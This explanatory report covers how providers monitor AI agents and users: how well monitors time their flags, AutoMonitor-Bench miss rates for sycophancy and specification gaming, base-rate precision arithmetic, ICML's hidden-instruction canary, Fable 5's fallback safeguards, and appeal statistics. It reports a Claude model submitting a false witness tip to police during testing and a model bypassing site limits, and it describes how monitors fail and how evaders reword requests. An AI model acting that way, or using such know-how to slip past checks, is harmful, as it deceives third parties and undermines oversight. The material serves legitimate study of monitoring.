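The monitors were much worse at timing their flags on split requests than at detecting the violations. Even the best set-up placed its first flag inside the window in only half of the harmful transcripts, and almost all the mistimed flags were early. They often fell on preparatory steps that caused no harm. Of 21 early flags that Pramod and colleagues inspected, one came when the conversation had contained nothing harmful. Strict counting explains some of the poor score. The intent-judging monitor often flagged the user's request one message before the agent agreed to it, and allowing four messages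 of grace raised the timely share by 14 to 27 percentage points in the five set-ups checked. Injections were easier to time because there is little to flag before the planted instruction arrives. The window for injections opens with the agent's next message and is usually two messages long.

An early flag is a smaller fault than a late one because it can still stop the attack, and the 10% limit already counts flags on permitted transcripts. But the reviewer then has to decide on thin evidence, a draft and a new email account. The policy determines whether a flag counts as early. If it forbids writing phishing messages, as the rule in the hospital case does, the draft at message 14 is already a violation.

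The same caution applies to the refusal test. When the agent refused at the point where it would first have done harm, monitors that judge actions still flagged 28–48% of transcripts on most models. Pramod and colleagues count these flags as false positives because the agent did nothing harmful. A provider that wants to find users who keep trying to misuse the agent would count many of these flags as correct.

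The figures for timely flags are also somewhat inflated because the thresholds came from the same transcripts that produced the scores. Choosing them on separate transcripts lowered Gemma's timely share on split requests by about 12 points on average. The start of the window is uncertain too. Claude Opus 5 chose it, and a model from another company chose exactly the same message in only 27 of 40 transcripts. The simulated attackers did not adapt to the monitor, but real ones may. On a service where violations are rare, a false-positive rate of 10% would overwhelm reviewers with false alarms.

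### Which misbehaviour monitors miss

A monitor of agents has to judge the AI model's conduct as well as the user's. *AutoMonitor-Bench* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, January 2026) tested 22 language models as monitors of model conduct. Its 3,010 samples form 1,505 pairs, each with one acceptable and one unacceptable response to a task. The samples cover three categories of misconduct. Safety and permission violations (1,172 samples) include help with harmful requests and code with security holes. Sycophancy and bias (962) covers models that answered correctly without a hint but wrongly with one, such as a user's claim to be certain. Specification gaming (876) means satisfying the letter of a task, or the test that scores it, without doing the job. Two reviewers had to agree on each gaming case.

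Yang and colleagues report the miss rate, which is 1 minus recall, and the false-alarm rate, which is the false-positive rate under another name. Each cell below gives the miss rate and then the false-alarm rate for monitors that answered only whether they had detected misbehaviour:

| Monitor | Safety and permissions | Sycophancy and bias | Specification gaming | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 49% / 29% | 29% / 25% | 18% / 50% | 36% / 32% |
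| DeepSeek-V3 | 1% / 47% | 33% / 21% | 10% / 65% | 17% / 41% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6% / 40% | 24% / 18% | 21% / 55% | 15% / 36% |
| Qwen3-14B | 14% / 52% | 49% / 14% | 38% / 47% | 30% / 39% |

Overall, the 22 models tested as monitors caught safety violations most often and missed sycophancy most often, because a hint can distort an argument without any single sentence showing it. GPT-4o-mini showed the opposite pattern, missing half of the safety violations. A single miss rate for "misbehaviour" would hide these differences, so a buyer should ask for figures by type. Models that missed fewer violations tended to raise more false alarms (the correlation between miss rate and false-alarm rate was −0.54).

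Requiring monitors to quote evidence had a similar effect. Gemini's misses fell from 15% to 7%, but its false alarms rose from 36% to 58%. Qwen3-14B was an exception, as its misses fell to 20% and its false alarms to 36%.

Training on known cases helped mainly with similar ones. After Yang and colleagues trained the small model Qwen3-4B to recognise insecure code, its miss rate on such code fell from 59% to zero, with 3% false alarms, but its miss rate on specification gaming in coding tasks rose from 49% to 86%. When they trained the model on their full set of 153,581 samples, it still missed 70% of gaming in coding tasks.

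These models are now old, and newer ones may do better. Part of the false-alarm rate also comes from the test. The monitors were told to look for "misbehavior" without a written definition, and Beno's coding monitors also did worse without one. For harmful questions, the labels came from people's preferences between two replies, and the less popular reply doesn't necessarily break any rule. The imbalance between types is harder to attribute to the test, because every monitor received the same vague instruction for all three.

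### The false tip in Philadelphia

On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent a false tip about an unsolved murder to a Philadelphia police website. Anthropic was having the model invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages, and no customer had asked for the tip. The model wrote that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description" near the scene, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). Anthropic discovered the submission on September 28, 72 days later, and told the police on October 7.

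A monitor could have stopped the false tip only between the model's decision to fill in the form and its pressing the button, which was about as short a time as in an injection. A monitor that read the transcript afterwards could only be late. By September, all that was left was to warn the recipient. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police learned of the tip only when the company told them. They then found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that nobody had forwarded it to them. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) rates the impact of this and similar cases as minimal. That is fair as to the outcome, but it was the police site's spam filter that kept the tip from investigators, and officials did not explain why the filter caught it. The police called the delay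 in detection and reporting "unacceptable".

A faster monitor might still have let the tip through. The model's instructions barred it from logging in, opening accounts, giving personal details, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but they did not bar it from sending forms. To flag the tip, a monitor that checked actions against that list would have had to classify a false witness statement as "destructive". The delay would also have mattered more in ordinary customer traffic, because a search that begins on day 72 finds nothing if the provider keeps conversations for only 30 days.

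Southern (2026), in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*, reported that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. But customers want agents that fill in forms on live sites, so a monitor has to judge each submission before the agent sends it.

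## Setting the alarm level when violations are rare

A monitor that checks every form before an agent submits it runs millions of times a day, and almost everything it checks is permitted. Even a very low false-positive rate can then produce far more false flags than true ones. The ratio of false to true flags depends on the prevalence of violations, the monitor's recall and its false-positive rate.

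### From error rates to precision

Let N be the number of sessions, p the prevalence, r the recall and f the false-positive rate. There are N × p violations, and the monitor flags N × p × r of them. There are N × (1 − p) permitted sessions, and it flags N × (1 − p) × f of those. Precision is true flags divided by all flags, so N cancels out:

precision = (p × r) / (p × r + (1 − p) × f)

This is Bayes' rule, which here converts the chance that a violation raises a flag into the chance that a flag is correct.

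Suppose a provider handles 10 million sessions a day, and 100 of them violate its policy. Its classifier has a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. It flags 90 violations and about 10,000 permitted sessions (9,999,900 × 0.001), so its precision is 90 / 10,090, or about 0.9%. Reviewers would open about 112 flagged sessions for each violation they found.

Even if the classifier caught all 100 violations, precision would rise only to about 1%. For half of the flags to be real violations, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 1 in 111,000.

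Security researchers faced this problem long before AI providers did. Axelsson (2000), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, describes a small computer network that writes a million log records a day. Two intrusions a day leave traces in ten records each, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. Even a detector that catches every intrusion can raise a false alarm on only about 1 in 100,000 harmless records if two-thirds of its alarms are to be real. If it raises one on 1 in 1,000, about 2% of its alarms are real. Several detectors of the time had false-alarm rates ten to a thousand times higher than Axelsson's scenario required.

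Axelsson also argued that low precision does harm even when staff have time to check every alarm, because they learn to ignore alarms. The evidence came from experiments in control rooms at places such as power stations and paper mills, since nobody had run similar experiments on security staff.

False alarms add up across the messages in a session, as they did across Beno's 23 rules, so the false-positive rate has to be measured per item the reviewer will open. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) gives the chance of at least one false flag in n independent checks as 1 − (1 − f)^n, where f is the false-positive rate per check. A rate of 5% per check becomes 40% over ten checks. In the example above, a rate of 0.1% per message would flag about 3% of permitted 30-message sessions, or nearly 300,000 sessions a day if all were that long. Checks within a real session are seldom independent,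 which lowers the session rate, but it is still higher than the per-message rate a vendor might quote.

### Adding a second check

Suppose a second, slower model reviews the classifier's flags and keeps 95% of the true ones. The result then depends on how many of the false ones it lets through:

| | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier alone | 90 | 10,000 | 0.9% |
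| Second model passes 1% of false flags | 85.5 | 100 | 46% |
| Second model passes 20% of false flags | 85.5 | 2,000 | 4% |

The provider needs to measure the second model's error rate on permitted sessions that the classifier has wrongly flagged, such as the hospital's email for a security drill. A vendor might accurately report that the second model flags only 1% of ordinary permitted sessions, but here the model is applied only to sessions the classifier has already flagged. Wording that caused the classifier's error may well cause the same error in the second model, especially if the two models are related, and then the 20% row is closer to what the provider will get.

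In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents* (Abbasi, Núñez and Shahraki, 2026), one detector flagged 12% of ordinary harmless sessions but 39% of "hard negatives", harmless sessions that are difficult to tell from attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, its precision would be 11.7% with only ordinary harmless sessions and 3.9% with only hard negatives. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the harmless sessions used to calculate it.

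Merging the scores of several detectors can lower precision. *Fusion Under Component Failure* (2026) reports that if 1% of images were AI-generated, one detector alone would have a precision of 57%, but an ensemble would have only 13% because its false-positive rate was 9.4 times higher.

Providers can also raise precision by running the check only where violations are more common. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* (2026) gives the example of a defence that stops 90% of attacks and interferes with 1% of harmless interactions. Its precision is 47.6% if 1 interaction in 100 is an attack and 8.3% if 1 in 1,000 is. Checking only high-value decisions, such as large money transfers, can raise the share of attacks among the cases checked. The check then catches no violations elsewhere, so this approach suits policies whose worst harms happen through a few recognisable actions.

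### A threshold based on costs

The provider still has to decide how suspicious a session must be before the monitor flags it. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) states the general principle that the best decision is the one with the lowest expected loss, given the probability of each outcome.

Let q be the probability that a particular session is a violation, M the cost of a miss and A the cost of a false alarm, and suppose correct decisions cost nothing. Leaving the session alone has an expected cost of q × M. Flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − q) × A. Flagging is the cheaper choice when

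q ≥ A / (A + M)

If a false alarm costs $5 in staff time and a miss costs $5,000, the threshold is 5 / 5,005, or about 0.1%, so the monitor should flag a session with even a 1 in 1,000 chance of being a violation. If a flag instead suspends the account automatically, and a wrongful suspension costs $2,000, the threshold rises to 2,000 / 7,000, or about 29%. A provider that uses one monitor both to queue sessions for review and to suspend accounts therefore needs two thresholds.

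The rule applies to the session right at the threshold. In the example, the average flagged session has a 0.9% chance of being a real violation, well above the 0.1% that would justify a $5 review. But some of the least suspicious of the 10,090 flagged sessions may fall below 0.1%, and those would not be worth reviewing.

The cost-based threshold also requires q to be a real probability, which a monitor's score often isn't. Suppose engineers adjusted the scores on a test set in which half the cases were violations, so that a score of 0.80 meant an 80% chance of a violation in that set, or odds of 4 to 1. In live traffic with 99,999 permitted sessions for each violation, the same score corresponds to odds of 4 to 99,999, or about 1 in 25,000. The provider has to correct scores for the rate of violations in live traffic before comparing them with the threshold.

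The harm from a missed violation is harder to estimate than the cost of a review, because the violation could be a spam message or an attack on a hospital. Gao describes two ways to set the alarm level, maximizing benefits minus costs or catching the most violations within a limit on false alarms, and uses the second because the experiments did not measure costs. A provider can do the same and base the limit on the number of reviews its staff can handle.

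### A threshold based on review capacity

Suppose the provider's staff can review 500 sessions a day. The monitor scores all the sessions from a typical day, and the provider sets the threshold at the 500th-highest score. Because violations are so rare, nearly all the flags will be false, so the false-positive rate must be about 500 in 10 million, or 0.005%. That is a twentieth of the classifier's current rate, and recall will fall by an amount that can be measured only from the monitor's scores. If staff review 500 sessions on a day with 100 violations, at least 400 will be false alarms, however good the monitor is.

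Given this limit, the second model's usefulness depends on the share of false flags it passes to the staff. If it passes 1%, about 186 sessions a day reach them, few enough that the provider could lower the classifier's threshold to catch more violations. If it passes 20%, about 2,086 sessions a day reach them, more than four times what they can review.

*Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) recommends choosing a threshold by the number of alerts a team can handle. Its detectors looked for failed agent runs, and their precision was 97–99% on a test set in which 87% of the runs were failures. Precision would be much lower if failures were rare. A detector with a recall of 63% and a false-positive rate of 10% would have a precision of 25% if 5% of runs failed and 6% if 1% did, so most of its alerts would be false.

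Even with a fixed threshold, the number of flags varies from day to day, and a wave of attacks can produce more flags than staff can review. If the provider instead reviews only the 500 highest scores each day, the workload stays constant, but some sessions that would be reviewed on a quiet day are missed on a busy one. The provider can avoid this for the most serious violations by keeping their threshold fixed and bringing in extra staff when flags rise.

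The case with the highest score isn't always the best one to review first. *Risk Is Not Review Value* (2026), which is about checking model answers for errors, proposes ranking cases by how likely an error is, how much harm it would do, how much work the review takes and whether a reviewer could do anything about it. Under this ranking, a session with a 5% chance of being an attack in progress may come before one that is almost certainly spam. The evidence for the ranking is modest. At a review budget of 20%, it nearly tied with ranking by risk alone on one measure and did better on another, but that advantage depended on the benchmark's assumptions about which errors reviewers could act on.

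### Thresholds a monitor cannot reach

A monitor may be unable to reach the provider's chosen false-positive rate. Many language-model monitors rate suspicion from 1 to 10. If 2% of permitted sessions get a 10, the strictest threshold short of flagging nothing still flags 2% of them, or about 200,000 a day in the example. The intent-judging monitor that Pramod and colleagues tested had this problem on injections. Averaging several ratings of each session produces finer scores, and some classifiers can report a probability instead of a rating. Neither method helps with permitted sessions that get the highest score every time.

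A strict threshold also requires a large sample of permitted sessions. Suppose a provider wants 95% confidence that its threshold will flag at most 5% of permitted sessions. It can score a sample of m permitted sessions and flag only sessions that score higher than all of them. This threshold is too low only if the sample contains none of the highest-scoring 5%, which has a probability of 0.95^m. This probability falls below 5% when m reaches 59, the figure Gao gives. By the same calculation, the provider would need 2,995 sessions for a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 300,000 for 1 in 100,000.

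A random sample of 300,000 sessions cannot simply be treated as permitted traffic. If 1 in 100,000 sessions is a violation, the sample would contain about three. If one of them had the highest score, the threshold would be set too high and the monitor would miss other violations. Somebody therefore has to check at least the highest-scoring sessions. Gao had only 23 independent permitted cases, too few to certify even a 10% limit on the false-positive rate, so the procedure set no threshold. That is safer than reporting a false-positive rate of zero for a monitor that never raises a flag.

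A threshold that holds on the sample can still fail on live traffic. In another of Gao's tests, thresholds set for a 10% false alarm rate produced rates of 18.7% and 20.0%. Changes in the tools that agents use can have a larger effect. Abbasi and colleagues' detector flagged 19% of harmless sessions, but 66% after they hid the names of all the tools it had learned about. A provider that gives its agents new tools should therefore recheck the threshold before relying on it.

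### Why accuracy, F1 and AUC mislead

Accuracy is the share of all verdicts that are correct. The classifier in the example makes about 10,010 mistakes in 10 million sessions, so its accuracy is 99.9%. A monitor that never flagged anything would make only 100 mistakes, for an accuracy of 99.999%. *Reasoning-Enhanced Rare-Event Prediction with Balanced Outcome Correction* (2026) gives a similar example of a model that is 99% accurate but detects no rare events.

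F1 avoids this error because it ignores permitted sessions that the monitor correctly leaves alone. But it includes precision, so it rises and falls with the share of violations in the test set. Abbasi and colleagues examined eleven evaluations of agent monitors and found that attacks or anomalies made up 16% to 86% of the test cases. On the test set with the 86% share, a monitor that flagged every case would have an F1 of about 0.93. The classifier in the example catches nine violations in ten, but its F1 in live traffic is about 0.02.

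Choosing a threshold to maximise F1 can also produce too many false alarms. *Thresholding Classifiers to Maximize F1 Score* (2014) proves that, when scores are true probabilities, the best threshold for F1 is never above 0.5. A provider that suspends accounts automatically may want much more certainty than that. The paper also proves that if a classifier has learned nothing and gives every case the same score, flagging every case maximises expected F1. F1 treats a miss and a false alarm as equally bad, which few providers would do deliberately.

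AUC measures only ranking, so it does not change with prevalence. It is useful for comparing monitors across test sets, but it averages over all thresholds, including those that would raise too many false alarms for the provider to use. One of Gao's monitors had an AUC of 0.92 but caught none of the 38 cases with unsafe behaviour when its threshold was set for a 5% false alarm rate.

Abbasi and colleagues give a less extreme example. They tested AlignmentCheck, a published prompt for judging whether an agent's latest action serves the user's goal, and found almost the same AUC with Llama 3.3 70B (0.930) as with Claude Sonnet 5.5 (0.934). But under the prompt's own flagging rule, Llama flagged 17.3% of harmless sessions and Claude 3.8%, while both caught about 90% of the attacks. If 2% of sessions were attacks, precision would be about 10% with Llama and 32% with Claude. A buyer should therefore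 ask for recall at a stated false-positive rate and calculate precision for a range of plausible prevalences.

### Forbidden AI use in peer review

Scientific conferences face the same calculation when they try to enforce limits on AI use, and each false flag accuses a named researcher. Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia (2026), in *Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection*, propose a framework for such cases. They work through a conference with 20,000 submissions and a detector with a recall of 80%:

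| Authors who break the rule | False-positive rate | True flags | False flags | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1% | 800 | 190 | 81% |
| 1% | 1% | 160 | 198 | 45% |
| 1% | 5% | 160 | 990 | 14% |

In practice, loosening the threshold would also catch a few more violators. But when 1% of authors break the rule, there are only 200 violators in total, so precision in the last row could not exceed 17% even if all of them were caught.

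The same detector would be far more useful where violations are common. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, Isley, Gaebler and Goel (2026) studied nearly 7,500 applications to a US master's programme that prohibited AI-written essays. A commercial detector flagged at least one essay from 56% of applicants in the latest cycle. If half of all applicants broke the rule, the detector in the table would have a precision of nearly 99% at a false-positive rate of 1%. The researchers could also check the commercial detector for false alarms on essays from before ChatGPT's release, and it flagged almost none. Few AI providers have comparable traffic from a time when the violation was nearly impossible.

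Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia want each venue to set the rate of false accusations it will tolerate before it sees any cases, with a stricter limit for heavier penalties. They also object that most detectors measure who wrote the text, when the rules are about what the reviewer did. A reviewer who writes an assessment and has a model correct the English complies with most venues' rules, but the text may look machine-written. Another who pastes a confidential manuscript into a public chatbot breaks the rules even if every word is their own. Lowering a detector's false-positive rate does not solve this problem, because its reference labels also describe who wrote the text. Their framework therefore adds evidence such as disclosures and tool logs, and it allows "insufficient evidence" as a finding. The framework is a proposal, and its arithmetic assumes that a venue would apply one detector to everyone.

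The International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) enforced a simpler rule in 2026. Some of its reviewers had agreed not to use language models at all. *On Violations of LLM Review Policies* (Agarwal, Dudik and colleagues, 2026) reports that the conference found 506 of these reviewers had used one anyway, in 795 reviews, or about 1% of all reviews. The conference rejected 497 papers, about 2% of submissions, because the reviewers their authors had designated had broken the rule.

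An ordinary detector with a 1% false-positive rate would have wrongly flagged about 100 of every 10,000 honest reviews. ICML instead hid an instruction in each paper's PDF for any language model reading it to include two particular phrases in the review. Software drew the phrases at random from a list of 170,000, so the chance of drawing any given pair was below 1 in 10 billion. A person then inspected every flagged review, partly to clear reviewers who had merely mentioned the hidden text. ICML estimates a 0.0001 chance of even one false flag among all the reviews covered by the ban.

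*Detecting LLM-Generated Peer Reviews* (Rao, Kumar and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that tests reviews for random phrases. The organisers can calculate the chance of a false match without assuming anything about how people write. A detector that judges style, by contrast, may repeatedly accuse an honest reviewer who happens to write like a model.

The number of possible phrases matters for the same reason as the number of distinct scores. To keep the chance of any false flag across 10,000 reviews at 1%, a standard correction allows each review a chance of only 1 in a million. Rao and colleagues tested several markers, including an opening phrase with 1,200 possible versions. That was far too few to meet the limit, so they developed a less conservative statistical test. ICML's list allowed billions of combinations.

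ICML achieved this precision by accepting an unknown number of misses. Its chairs say the check is easy to get around and may catch only the most careless reviewers, and the check was public knowledge for almost the whole review period. The share of reviews that broke the rule could therefore be much higher than the 1% that the conference caught. The conference published its error rate eight days after announcing the rejections, whereas Diaz-Rodriguez and Jia would have required it to set a limit on that rate before the first case.

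## Acting on a flag and correcting wrong decisions

ICML rejected papers because of a flag, so it had to be almost certain that each flag was right. Most flags have milder consequences, and a provider can act on weaker evidence when a mistake does little damage and is easy to undo.

### From a log entry to a police report

| Response | What the provider does | Harm if the flag is wrong | Confidence needed |
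|---|---|---|---|
| Log | Records the flag for later analysis | Some loss of privacy | Very low |
| Warn | Tells the user that a request may break the rules | Annoyance, and some users abandon permitted work | Low |
| Fallback | Passes the request to a less capable model | A worse answer | Low to moderate |
| Block | Refuses the request | No answer, though the user can reword it or go elsewhere | Moderate |
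| Suspend | Closes the account | Loss of all permitted use, and sometimes of data or income | High, usually after a person has read the material |
| Report | Gives the user's identity and messages to the authorities | A police visit or an investigation, which the provider cannot undo | High, but lower when lives may be at risk |

The last column follows from the cost-based threshold, A / (A + M), where A is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss. If a miss costs $5,000 and a needless fallback costs the user $50 in lost time, the fallback is worth using when the probability of a violation is at least about 1%, compared with 29% for the suspension in the earlier example. But M should include only the harm that the response would prevent, which is very little for a suspension if the account's owner opens another account the same day.

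At OpenAI, most enforcement involves only the company and the user, even when the ban is for violence. Staff investigate cases with signs of serious real-world harm more deeply, rating the risk against structured criteria before deciding whether to tell the police.

Reports about child abuse images are far more common. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* counts 126,597 of them in the first half of 2026. In these reports the image itself is the evidence, and it often matches a known image. A violent conversation is only weak evidence of what the user will do next, so deciding whether to report it takes much more judgment.

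Some responses also affect people who did nothing wrong. Anthropic bases its warnings to API customers on violations across the customer's entire account, so a company can receive a warning because of a few of its users. Anthropic can also put a whole organisation on hold even when a member's own account is in good standing.

### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic relied heavily on fallback when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. Classifiers checked requests for cybersecurity, for biology and chemistry, and for distillation (training a competing model on a model's answers). When a classifier flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered instead, and the user got a notice. Anthropic argued that an answer from Opus was far better for the user than a refusal.

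Anthropic made the classifiers broad on purpose. Its earlier classifiers had blocked only a narrow set of questions about biological weapons, and it no longer trusted that to be enough. One reason was a test in which Mythos-class models, the group that includes Fable 5, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the virus shells that carry gene therapies into cells. They did this better than specialised protein models, without any training for the task. The same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus. Anthropic wanted to release Fable 5 quickly and had no narrower classifier ready, so it sent most biology and chemistry requests, including ordinary science, to Opus. It admitted that this would catch harmless requests.

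The safeguards triggered in under 5% of sessions on average, but the rate for a particular user could be very different. A novelist might never see a fallback, while a biologist would see one on most questions.

A diverted homework question about enzymes may or may not count as a false positive, depending on the policy. It does if the policy forbids helping to make weapons. If the policy is to send most biology questions to Opus, the classifier worked as intended and the fault is in the rule. A provider can make its error rate look better by measuring against the second policy, so a buyer should ask which policy the figure is based on.

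### What the fallback did to benchmark scores

The classifiers soon flagged requests from independent testers. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article written while the model was temporarily unavailable, reports that a flagged API request was refused unless the customer had turned on the fallback. In the Claude Code programming tool, the fallback was automatic, but the notice went into a separate log entry, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model had answered.

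Vals AI, a company that tests models, scored Fable 5 both ways:

| Test | Opus 4.8 answers flagged questions | Refusals count as failures |
|---|---|---|
| Vals Index (overall) | 75.14% | 74.92% |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 93.18% | 55.56% |

The overall score hardly changed, but on GPQA Diamond the model dropped from second place to 94th. The gap of 37.6 percentage points consists of correct answers that came from Opus, so the classifiers must have flagged at least that share of the questions. Benchmark questions are known in advance to be harmless, so the false-positive rate on this test, measured against a policy on misuse, was at least 37.6%. That is closer to a real false-positive rate than most published figures, but it applies only to difficult science questions.

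Other testers found smaller effects. Artificial Analysis, which combines ten tests into one index, saw fallbacks on about 8% of tasks and still ranked the mixture of the two models first. On Agents' Last Exam, a set of long tasks for AI agents, the pass rate was 22.8% on tasks Fable 5 completed alone and 17.6% on tasks where Opus stepped in. The classifiers mostly diverted science questions, and part of the gap may arise because those were harder. The ARC Prize Foundation did not run its verified tests because Anthropic's 30-day storage rule would have exposed its private questions.

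A buyer who wants to know what Fable 5 can do for them should look at scores from their own field that include refusals and fallbacks. Even those scores go out of date when Anthropic adjusts a classifier.

### Hidden safeguards and their reversal

A fourth set of safeguards covered requests about developing frontier language models, such as building the systems that train them. The original system card, the safety document that accompanies a model, said these safeguards "will not be visible to the user" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Fable 5 would still answer, but less effectively. Software might rewrite the prompt, add a steering vector (which shifts the model's internal activity in a chosen direction), or use a version of the model with slightly altered weights.

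Anthropic had disclosed that the safeguards existed but did not tell users when they applied. After an angry reaction, the company told Fortune (2026) that it would make them visible. "We made the wrong tradeoff," a spokesperson said. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) records the change on June 11, two days after launch.

A serious argument for hiding a check is that a hidden check can be narrower. An evader who sees a notice learns which wording set off the classifier and can reword the request and try again. Engineers then have to catch similar wordings too, many of which come from people with permitted purposes. Someone who gets no notice has less reason to reword. Anthropic had expected its hidden safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic, from fewer than 0.1% of organisations, according to the summary of the card on jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki. When it made them visible,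 it warned of more false positives. That fits the argument, although the company attributed the extra errors to refining the classifiers against new threats.

The argument against silently degrading answers is that users cannot contest a decision they do not know about. Suppose an engineer asks for help with a permitted training experiment and gets worse code without being told. The engineer may conclude that the idea was bad and drop it, or may publish a wrong result. A refusal would at least have sent them to another tool. Anthropic would also learn less about false positives, because users cannot report the ones they never notice. Any customer who got a poor answer could wonder whether a safeguard had caused it, so suspicion would spread well beyond 0.03% of traffic. Benchmark testers would have been worse off too, because they could separate Fable's answers from Opus's only by using the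 record that the fallback left.

The case for telling a user about a flag is stronger when the provider's response to it degrades the user's work. A hidden log entry is easier to defend because it leaves the answer unchanged. When a provider does tell the user, it can limit what evaders learn by naming the subject that triggered the safeguard but not the wording or the score.

Fable 5 soon became unavailable for an unrelated reason. US export controls took effect on June 12, and Anthropic suspended the model for everyone until July 1 because it could not check users' nationality (Anthropic, *Redeploying Fable 5*, 2026). The model returned with a more cautious classifier, which UC Today expected to flag more routine coding and debugging (*Anthropic Restores Fable 5 and Mythos*). In August, Anthropic cut the biology blocks by about 85%, according to Constantin (*Anthropic loosens Claude Fable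 5's biology safeguards*, 2026).

### What ban and appeal figures show

A fallback costs the user one good answer. A ban costs them the whole service, and the main public evidence on wrongful bans comes from appeals. Anthropic has published figures for four half-years, starting with Anthropic's *Platform Security* (2025):

| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Overturned, share of appeals | Overturned, share of bans |
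|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

A false-positive rate is a share of all rule-abiding accounts. Anthropic does not publish how many of those there are, so neither 10.6% nor 0.37% can be read as the rate for 2026.

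The two percentages are more useful for estimating how many bans were wrong. If every overturned ban was wrong and no others were, the total is 42,000, or 0.37% of all bans. If people who did not appeal were as likely to be innocent as those who did, the total is about 1.2 million (10.6% of 11.4 million). The second estimate is almost 30 times the first, and there is no way to tell from these figures which is closer to the truth.

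The true figure could be near the low end, because someone who runs thousands of fake accounts has little reason to appeal each one. But many innocent people don't appeal either. They may open a new account, switch to a competitor, or assume that nobody will read the form. Reviewers can also reject a valid appeal or give a guilty user a second chance. Calculating a false-positive rate from either estimate would also require the number of rule-abiding accounts, which is missing. If there were 200 million, a number chosen only for illustration, the rate would be 0.02% or 0.6%.

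From the second half of 2025 to the first half of 2026, bans and appeals both rose nearly eightfold, but overturned bans rose almost 25-fold. Monitors may have become less accurate, or reviewers may have become more lenient. A single faulty rule could also have produced many bans that were easy to reverse. The reports do not break down the figures by reason, so any of these explanations is possible.

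The half-years are not strictly comparable, because the stated grounds changed as well. The first two reports mention only the usage policy, while in January 2026 Anthropic also listed its terms of service and the rules on supported regions. Timing adds some noise too, because an appeal that succeeds in January may concern a ban from November.

### Wrongful bans at Discord and Meta

The chat service Discord uses software that compares uploaded images with known harmful material, and harmless images that look similar can trigger false positives. Discord meant to pause a user's uploads after a flag while a staff member checked the image. According to the company's statement, quoted in GMX's *Discord apologises for bug which mistakenly banned over 8,000 accounts*, a bug instead banned the accounts and kept the bans in place after staff had reviewed the images and cleared the users.

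About 8,200 accounts lost access this way from May 2026 after users uploaded harmless images. Another 200 lost access over one weekend in July after users uploaded images of grids, such as chessboards and Minecraft inventories. Discord publicly admitted the problem on July 7, according to AI Incident Database's *Incident 1585* (2026). Discord said it had restored everyone's access, but users attached a note to the announcement disputing this, according to Windows Central's *We've unbanned everyone affected by this bug*.

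The bug was in the link between a reviewer's decision and the user's account, so better detection would not have fixed it. The image matching was no worse than Discord had expected. A simple daily check for accounts that reviewers had cleared but that were still banned would probably have found the bug in May.

Meta has gone further in taking people out of the process. In March 2026 it said it would give AI more power to judge which Facebook and Instagram accounts break its rules and to handle appeals. *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026) describes how this affected Camille Hanson, who runs an English-teaching business with nearly a million followers. Meta flagged Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. Hanson appealed, and a week later Meta rejected the appeal and ruled out further review. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking for explanations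 and for human review of appeals.

Meta replied that its new tools make 13% fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10% more violations. It also said that its older tools had banned all five accounts the New York Times asked about. If so, those cases are poor evidence against the new tools. But the 13% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many mistakes the staff made, or whether Meta counted mistakes in bans, appeals or both. Even a model that makes fewer mistakes overall may well repeat a mistake when it reviews an appeal against its own decision, as a second monitor tends to repeat the first one's errors.

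Reviewers also can't find some mistakes by looking at the account's content. Athenia Rodney, who runs a community group, lost several accounts over alleged child exploitation material after hackers hijacked them. Rodney sent identity documents, complained to a US regulator and wrote to Meta staff, but got the accounts back only after the newspaper stepped in. Meta restored another user's account, banned it again within days and then restored it again.

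### What a working appeal needs

These cases point to fairly modest requirements, starting with a reason specific enough for the user to answer. A language teacher who is told only "fraud and deception" cannot know which post or payment to explain. In the hospital case, the employee could send the right letter only after learning that the email about passwords was the problem. Providers worry, with some justification, that detailed reasons will help evaders. Naming the rule and the conversation gives away much less than revealing the score or the words that raised it, and is usually enough for an honest user.

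The appeal should then reach a person who did not make the first decision and can reverse it. Discord's reviewers looked at the images and reached the right verdict, but that did not lift the ban. A reviewer also needs permission to consider evidence from outside the account, such as proof that someone hacked it. AI can sort appeals and collect the relevant messages, but letting it issue the final refusal brings back the problem of repeated errors.

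A deadline for deciding appeals matters because a late correction may not help someone who earns a living through the account very much. Anthropic limits the damage by letting banned users log in to reach the appeal form, delete their accounts and, in most cases, export their data. But on its help page, it promises a reply only "as soon as we can" and warns of longer waits than normal. A provider that can't review every appeal quickly could review those from business accounts first, or restore limited access in low-risk cases while the user waits.

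When a provider reverses a ban, it has to undo the ban's effects. It should restore the user's data and any linked accounts, and correct the record so that the same flag does not trigger another ban. If it sent a report to the authorities, it should tell them the report was mistaken. Support staff can check that access has been restored by asking a sample of successful appellants whether they can log in.

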